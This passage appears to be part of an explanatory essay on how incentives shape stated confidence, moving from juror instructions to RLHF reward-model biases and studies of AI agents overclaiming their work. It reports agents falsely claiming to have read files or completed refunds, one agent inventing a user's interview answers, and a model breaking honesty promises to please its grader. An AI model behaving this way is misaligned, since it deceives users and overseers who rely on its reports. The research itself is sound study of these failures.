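*The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich) also found that defence experts significantly reduced guilty verdicts in a firearms case. An opposing expert gives jurors a reason they couldn't have worked out for themselves to doubt the prosecution's certainty. However, the fingerprint study didn't vary whether the prosecution's expert was right, so a defence expert who exaggerated the doubts might have cut convictions just as much. Opposing experts also protect only the defendants who can get them.

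### Telling jurors to doubt a confident witness

Judges can warn jurors that a confident eyewitness may be wrong. The California Supreme Court considered such warnings in a case where a man beat a woman unconscious in a motel. She first picked out the defendant's photograph in hospital while under anaesthesia. Three months later a detective showed her the same photograph, and she said "for sure it was [him]." At trial she said it was impossible for her not to recognise his face. The judge told jurors to consider 15 factors, including how certain she had been.

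In *People v. Lemcke*, Groban (2021) wrote for the court that this instruction was not unfair enough to overturn the conviction, but that it could reinforce a common mistake about confidence. The court told trial judges to omit the certainty factor, unless the defendant wanted it, until officials had reviewed it. The Judicial Council of California's revised instruction, *CALCRIM No. 315. Eyewitness Identification* (2024), warns that certainty "may not be a reliable indicator of accuracy". It also suggests that jurors ask how soon the witness became certain and whether the police did anything to increase that certainty.

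A witness's confidence can be informative at first and lose its value later. According to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, confidence at the first identification is strongly related to accuracy if the police use good procedures. By the time of the trial, the witness has usually learned that the police and prosecutors agree with her. Jurors don't seem to allow for this. In *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt*, Slane and Dodson (2022) combined 35 studies and found that confidence had a modest effect on jurors (0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations), about the same whether the witness expressed it at the identification or at the trial.

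A good warning would therefore make jurors trust weak identifications less and strong ones about as much as before. New Jersey introduced a detailed jury instruction on memory and police line-ups in 2012. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a mock murder trial. The police followed recommended procedures in the version with a strong identification, while in the weak version the officer knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice.

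| Instruction | Convicted, weak identification | Convicted, strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The new instruction cut convictions by more than half, but jurors were no better at telling a good identification from a bad one. It therefore helps guilty defendants identified in careful line-ups avoid conviction, as well as innocent defendants identified in careless ones.

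Longer teaching may work better. Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, in which 293 students read about a murder trial. With standard instructions, about 30% voted guilty whether the eyewitness identification was strong or weak. After a 24-slide presentation on how to evaluate eyewitnesses, 55% voted guilty when the identification was strong and 16% when it was weak. It isn't clear who would give such a lesson in a real trial, or whether tired jurors would absorb it.

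### What the penalties cost

Courts rarely penalise needless vagueness, so people can avoid a penalty for false claims by saying less, even when they know something useful. Suppose a surveyor is 95% sure that a house has no structural damage. A clear answer earns him 4 more than a vague one, but he will owe 100 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is 5, which is more than the 4 he would gain, so he writes that the house "may warrant further investigation", and the buyer never learns how sure he was. A proper scoring rule would avoid this problem because his best answer would be "95%".

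In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many company forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. Companies therefore attach long lists of risks, and investors may struggle to find the ones that worry the managers.

Professionals can also protect their records by refusing difficult work. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with patients elsewhere. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier on average than before, relative to those elsewhere, and sicker heart patients had worse outcomes. Surgeons had an incentive to turn down risky patients because the adjustment couldn't capture everything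 they knew about a patient. A roofer who has to guarantee every repair will likewise refuse a job with a 70% chance of success, even if the customer would accept those odds.

Penalties also weaken when results take years to arrive. If a consultant's firm has a 50% chance of closing before her ten-year forecast can be checked, the amount she can expect to refund falls by half, as it does when half of the customers never claim.

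Finally, the parties have to agree on what counts as failure. IARPA's staff avoided most disputes by choosing questions that would have clear answers, generally within a year, but many clients need advice on questions without clear answers. A roofer can promise that a roof won't leak for five years, and both sides will know if it does. A management consultant who offered a refund if the company's culture didn't improve would probably disagree with the client about what counted as improvement.

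## What raters and reward models prefer, and what models learn from it

Companies train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Like many clients, these raters can't always check the answers they are judging. Companies also train models with automatic tests that check, for example, whether a program gives the right output or an answer matches an answer key. Both methods can lead a model to overclaim, but in different ways.

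### How a taste for confidence becomes a reward

Researchers usually call approval-based training *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They do this for many pairs.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict which answer raters would choose.
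3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the second step. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

Here *R* is the score, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

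Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and raters who don't know it compare these answers:

- "The answer is Canberra."
- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."

If 70% of raters choose the direct answer over the hedged one, the reward model's training loss is lowest when the model scores the direct answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same raters would presumably also prefer direct wording for a wrong answer, such as "Sydney". The reward model therefore learns to add about 0.85 for direct wording, whether or not the answer is right.

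In the third step, the language model's hedged answers score lower than its direct ones, so training makes hedging rarer. Raters chose the hedged answer 30% of the time, but the language model gets the highest score by never hedging. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a language model that almost never hedges, although developers often limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour.

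The raters may have sensibly preferred direct wording, since it was a sign of accuracy if the original model hedged mostly when it was likely to be wrong. Training then makes the model sound direct about everything, so directness no longer indicates accuracy, just as cheap talk leads every advisor to claim 80%.

### Audits of reward models

Leng and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a public benchmark and added made-up confidence scores. The reward models consistently rated an answer higher when it came with a score between 7 and 10 than when the same answer came with a score between 0 and 3, even if it was the worse answer in its pair.

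Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five, including the top model on a widely used leaderboard. They used questions with known answers and began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their view, a reward model that can answer the questions itself should rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

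All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained a hedge. A language model can therefore sometimes get a higher reward for a direct wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

The audits don't establish that reward models penalise every expression of doubt. Fein and colleagues tested a hedge close to the "I am not sure" that put people off in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, and didn't test an answer that gave a 70% probability. Leng and colleagues used numbers, but a confidence of 2 out of 10 implies that the answer is probably wrong, and few raters would like that either.

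Reward models can also have biases that people don't share. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, but reward models gave a higher score to a vague one that listed broad points. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier bias towards length. If a reward model scores confident answers higher, that is therefore only weak evidence that the raters whose choices it learned from preferred them.

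### How much users rely on confident models

Zhou and co-authors reported in 2024 that English-language models often sound certain when they are wrong, and that English speakers rely on them too much. In earlier work, they had suggested that approval-based training was one cause, because people prefer answers that sound more certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended the research to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

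Three models from 2024 answered about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language and were prompted to say how certain they were. Across the languages, 15% of the strongly worded answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 49% for the smaller. This is partly because the Llama models got more questions wrong in general. But their strongly worded answers were also no more accurate than their hedged ones, so users couldn't tell from the wording which answers were more likely to be right.

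Rathi and colleagues then asked bilingual people hard trivia questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" Participants saw only the opening words of an AI model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. In every language, they relied on strongly worded answers often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong ones.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, and 59% of its expressions of certainty in that language were weak. The extra hedging may not have protected Japanese users, because the same bilingual people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. They may have taken the Japanese hedges as politeness rather than as a sign of doubt.

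The models in this study expressed certainty because the prompts told them to. Without such prompts, models often give plain answers that don't indicate how sure they are, and Zhou and co-authors found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but 40.2% of the answers without one were also wrong.

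### Training on approval

To show that approval-based training makes models overconfident, an experimenter has to train a model and see what changes. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much language models pick up the biases of the reward models used to train them.

Leng and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias towards high confidence scores makes language models overconfident. They trained two small language models, with seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ordinary approval-based training generally made the models more accurate but worsened their calibration. The researchers then trained them again with a reward model they had corrected for the bias. These versions were better calibrated than versions trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that its bias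 caused some of the overconfidence.

A model can also win approval by making a better case for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

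| Task | Source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more correct. For programming, Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward that imitated a hurried rater. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

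The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

But the question-answering experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The language model usually received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Since the reward models couldn't assess whether its answers were correct,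 training could reward little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason step by step. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the other changes but kept the passages short, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so the more accurate model's remaining mistakes may also have been more convincing.

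Wen and colleagues' question-answering results therefore apply mainly when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the facts. The programming results are stronger evidence, although the model saw shortened descriptions of about 30% of the problems. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the effect in ordinary training is as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

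### Training on automatic tests

An automatic test doesn't reward confident wording, but it can still reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

This kind of reward also does not depend on how confident the model says it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

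A behaviour that the reward ignores may also change more or less at random. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small model to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 separate times with a reward for solving puzzles and none for admitting failure. The trained versions solved similar shares of the puzzles (34% to 49%), but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of them.

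On average, the share of failures the model admitted fell only slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%. Ten of the trained versions admitted failure more often than the original model and ten less often, so rewarding success didn't consistently teach the model to hide its failures. With larger models, the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 2% to 59%. A developer who trained a model only once could therefore get a fairly honest or a very dishonest one.

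### When a test can't check every claim

Automatic tests give a model a more direct reason to overclaim when they can confirm one answer but not the alternative. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. But no set of tests can prove that a program is correct.

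Suppose the reward is *b* for saying "correct", with no check, and *r* for a confirmed bug. If the program does have a bug, and the model has a probability *p* of finding an input that reveals it, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. A false "correct" always earns *b*. Honesty therefore pays better only if

*pr* > *b*

For one of the two models that Bottman and Oblomkov tested on programs, *p* was 0.735 before this training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In their experiments, which also covered logic problems and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed when the reward for a confirmed bug was above the threshold, and usually collapsed when it was well below. Some models whose reward was just below the threshold recovered because training raised *p* quickly enough.

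Rewarding honesty too much caused a different error. When *pr* was three times *b*, both programming models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

On one set of logic problems, training led the model to stop giving the right answer, but a simple detector could still read that answer from the model's internal activity. The model's behavior is closer to deliberate exaggeration than to plain error, though the result doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

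### Learning what the grader wants

With enough training, a model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

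The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
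|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two sets of late copies started from the same model, so the documents must have caused the difference. The evidence that training made the model more sensitive to the grader is less direct, because it comes from one run with no comparison run. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests: the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders.

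This experiment was about an automatic grader, so it doesn't show that human approval has the same effect. It also suggests that a model trying to please its grader need not be dishonest, because the late copies kept their promise most often when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty.

### Rewarding calibration

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that overconfidence would cost the model something. The model gives an answer and states a probability *q* that the answer is right. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in *q*. If its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

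*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The penalty is the proper scoring rule from the earlier advisor example, so the language model does best by stating *q* = *p*. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

The reward for being right is also necessary. A model rewarded only for calibration could score perfectly by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, honest reporting earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

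On the questions used in training, calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead many users. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

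The better-calibrated model wrote longer responses, averaging 249 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 92, because it also reasoned about its uncertainty. Without this reasoning, it used only 113 tokens, and its calibration error was 0.09. A version trained on some example analyses and then on mathematics was the best calibrated on unfamiliar questions, but it answered only 43.8% of them correctly, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

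### Penalising wrong answers

A simpler method gives the model a way to avoid guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, rewarded a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected reward only if

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, for example, the model should answer only when it has more than a 91% chance of being right. The table shows the results on difficult school mathematics problems.

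| Penalty λ | Should answer above | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by only one percentage point. The larger penalty removed more errors, but the model, like the surgeons who turned away risky patients, also stopped answering many questions it could have got right. On a set of logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model stop answering altogether.

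Just telling a model about a penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, they should have answered only when their confidence was above 99%.

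Other researchers have trained models to take a safe alternative when they are likely to fail. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that adding an intermediate reward for the safe option did not work reliably. A modified training method worked better, and the models largely kept their ability to solve the tasks.

### Correcting reward models

Most of these rewards need an answer key, which doesn't exist for a business plan or medical advice. Leng and colleagues tried two ways to correct approval-based training without one. In one, they retrained the reward model to score confidence higher when it accompanied an answer raters preferred and lower when it accompanied an answer they rejected. In the other, they left the reward model unchanged but adjusted the final reward, so that high confidence received a higher reward when an answer scored above the recent average and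 a lower reward when it scored below.

Both methods improved calibration without much loss of accuracy. On one set of school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. However, both methods treat an answer that raters would like as correct. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to score well, the corrected reward is still higher when the model sounds sure of it.

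Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted it when the model scored new answers. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

The same technique was less reliable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Ideally, a reward model would reward high confidence only when the answer is right. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias.

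### Rewarding admissions of failure

Feng and colleagues tried to preserve models' existing tendency to admit failure. Whenever a model failed a task, they penalised it for moving away from its original way of responding. This made admissions of failure much more consistent across training runs. But it also made the small models less successful at the tasks, while the larger models they tested did slightly better.

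Joglekar and co-authors (2025) at OpenAI rewarded reports explicitly by having the model write a separate "confession" about its work, with its own reward. If that reward doesn't depend on how well the original task went, the model loses nothing by admitting a failure. But a grader still has to judge whether the confession is true, and a grader that couldn't find a fault in the work may not notice that the confession leaves it out.

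### Raters who can check

Approval-based training need not reward overclaiming if raters know the answer. Suppose raters who know the capital of Australia still choose the direct "Canberra" 70% of the time, but choose the hedged "Sydney" over the direct one 90% of the time. Direct wording then adds 0.85 to the score of a right answer and takes ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, off the score of a wrong one. If the reward model learns this difference, the language model gains by dropping the hedge only when

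0.85*p* − 2.2(1 − *p*) > 0

This is true when *p* is above about 72%. Below that, the language model does better by admitting doubt, even though the raters prefer direct answers when those answers are right.

People who don't know the answer can also respond sensibly to doubt, if it appears where the advice is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns of a shared task in which the AI model was wrong. Acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. But when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, only 69% of the hedges fell on wrong turns, and they had no statistically significant effect.

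If raters accept stated probabilities, as Gaertig and Simmons's participants did, training on their ratings is less likely to teach a model to claim certainty. The model could still overstate the probabilities, but a developer could detect this by checking thousands of its answers against an answer key.

Checking a model's work becomes harder as its tasks get longer. A rater can look up the capital of Australia in seconds. Wen and colleagues' raters had ten minutes for each program and could run it themselves, but they still approved almost half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training. Developers can pay experts to spend longer or use other AI models as judges, but experts are expensive and AI judges can also be fooled.

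## How often AI agents overstate their own work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, such as by opening files and running programs, and then reports what it did. The user often reads only the report, since checking hundreds of steps would take away much of the benefit of using an agent. But the computer can record every step, so researchers can compare the report with what the agent did, which they can rarely do with a human consultant.

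### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for twelve models with a test called OverclaimBench. It has five tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the settings of a company's computer infrastructure
- deciding whether payments software is ready for release
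- vetting 240 mathematical proofs
- planning a software team's work from 519 documents

Each agent had to write a short brief and explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers didn't sabotage any tools or give agents a reason to hide anything. The eight commercial models could each hold all of a task's files in working memory at once. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, which left 1,140 runs.

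The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tools had shown it at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient definition, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge compared each of these incomplete reviews with the list of unread files and found that 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4% after rounding. The table also shows how many of the researchers' planted defects went unreported.

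| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed to have read everything | 409 | 58.2% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments software, "not a sample", but it had skipped 46. One of the skipped files contained the only planted defect that its review missed.

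The silent omissions are harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had not read 85 of them. A human reviewer might also skip files that looked unimportant and not list them. But these agents had been asked to explain the scope of their review, so a user could reasonably assume they had read every file unless they said otherwise.

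The lenient definition also misses some exaggeration. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines. The researchers counted this review as complete because the model had seen at least one line of every proof. Of the runs counted as complete, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Every model misled users in more than half of the reviews where it hadn't read everything, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The table shows what six of the models did in these reviews.

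| Model | Incomplete runs out of 100 | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6 looks like one of the most honest models if only false claims count, but it did not report two thirds of the gaps in its work. A developer who penalised only explicit falsehoods could therefore end up with an agent that says less.

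Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. But when an agent admits a gap, the user knows where to look next. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

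In a further experiment, six of the models repeated the tasks with and without helper agents. Requiring helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of the incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers improve coverage without improving honesty. Across all 600 reviews, though, helpers reduced the share that were misleading from 46% to about 31%. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been the hardest to report accurately, because the main agent might not have known what its helpers had skipped.

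These rates come from five demanding tasks, which are too few to show how often agents overclaim in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. They also used large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim.

### Refunds that never happened

An agent can also do every step and still report a result it didn't achieve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied *false success*, in which an agent says a task is done but the underlying records show otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

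Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, in which another AI model played the customer. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of them. He sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claimed success, such as "has been processed", or admitted failure, such as "I cannot". About a fifth were ambiguous. He checked 200 of the others by hand and agreed with the automatic label 91.5% of the time.

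False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the airline and retail conversations, only the agent could change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer could also act and check the result, for instance by seeing whether a phone worked. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone can check them.

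But the comparison doesn't isolate checking as the cause, and Advani doesn't claim that it does. Telecom was the only domain of its kind, had just 15 cases of false success, and differed from the others in more than who could check. Phone repairs may fail in more obvious ways than refunds do, and the search phrases might suit refunds better than repairs.

Even if checking did make the difference, the agents may not have become more honest. A customer who replies that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent another chance to fix the problem or admit that it failed, so the last message might be accurate even if an earlier one was false. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to give agents the same tasks, choose at random which customers could check the result, and count false claims throughout the conversation.

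Advani found more false success in a second benchmark, where agents used simulated apps for things like shopping and music. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, so he didn't have to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded status. But the models were older, and Advani left out types of agent that always recorded success when they finished.

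### AI judges that trust a confident ending

Companies could have a second AI model read each conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions, and found that they did this badly. Between a conversation that ended in false success and one that ended in real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the judges exactly what the task required didn't help.

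Three of the judges rated conversations as much more successful when the agent confidently said it had completed the task than when it admitted failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened in the database. Jurors and clients respond in much the same way when they have no feedback on a speaker's accuracy. Some gap makes sense because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but the judges also gave credit to agents whose confident statements were false.

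Confident endings can't fully explain the judges' poor performance, because they did poorly even when Advani removed the final message. The best judge scored 64% without the message and about 58% with it. The judges also did little better than chance on the app benchmark, which had no closing messages. Advani thinks they took long sequences of actions there as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

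Simple text classifiers, which only learn which words and short phrases tend to appear in each kind of conversation, did better than the judges. On customer-service tasks not seen in training, they picked out the false success about 83% of the time. If a company's staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of conversations, they would catch 72% of false successes using a classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

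The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled conversations in the same benchmark, whereas the judges had no examples. Advani had also used phrases to label the false successes, so a classifier might partly have learned to recognise those phrases. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the classifiers' success, because those trained without the final message did almost as well. But when he trained a classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its success rate fell to about 69%. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

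The AI judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because the researchers gave it a list of the files the agent hadn't read. It only had to decide whether the report disclosed that these files were unread. The judge assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that it was consistent, but it could still have repeated the same mistake.

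### Overclaiming in real work

Serious overclaiming appears in a much smaller share of sessions in real use. Researchers analysed 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. They used an AI judge to find cases where the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of its work, then used a second model to challenge each finding the judge had called severe. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case, meaning that the agent blatantly misled the user or made a claim that hid something with serious consequences.

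In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product and record the answers. The interview tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up answers to every question, saved them as the user's decisions for other agents to follow, and showed the user a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from.

The studies count different things and divide them by different totals, so the 2% is not evidence that agents are forty times more honest in real work than in OverclaimBench.

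| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share of incomplete or failed tasks | Share of all runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews | False claims and silent gaps | 80% | 55% |
| Customer service | False claims of success | 36% | 6% |
| Real coding sessions | Severe misrepresentation only | Unknown | About 2% |

Most customer-service conversations ended in success, so the agents had no failures to misreport. Many real coding sessions probably succeeded too, but nobody knows how many contained unfinished work. The study of real sessions also reports severe cases separately from milder ones, whereas OverclaimBench counts a review as misleading even if the agent only failed to mention skipping one harmless file.

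Omissions are also harder to find in real sessions. In OverclaimBench, the researchers knew which files each agent was supposed to read. A judge of a real session has to work out what the agent should have done, then search the whole transcript to confirm that it didn't. The researchers said such cases were difficult to detect, and called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. The 2% figure is therefore better read as a cautious estimate of blatant cases than as a measure of how often agents mislead people. If other users' sessions were similar, it would still amount to 20,000 sessions in every million.

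In a study of 20,574 real-world coding sessions that Smyth and colleagues cite, inaccurate reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which agents acted against their users' wishes. This is a percentage of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't show how likely a session is to contain an inaccurate report.

### What developers and evaluators report

Developers test their own models for overclaiming and publish some of the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card that Anthropic published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, a test involving long file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 39% of its runs. Both figures can be right, because a model that has become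 much more honest on one kind of task may still overclaim often on another.

Anthropic also reviewed 886 sessions of its staff's everyday use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring failures from that review, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But the company found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie when it judged the lie to be fairly harmless.

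Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, has a related weakness. In a trial with teams of scientists, Anthropic found that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A scientist who relied on its judgement might overstate the importance of a result even if the model had reported every step accurately.

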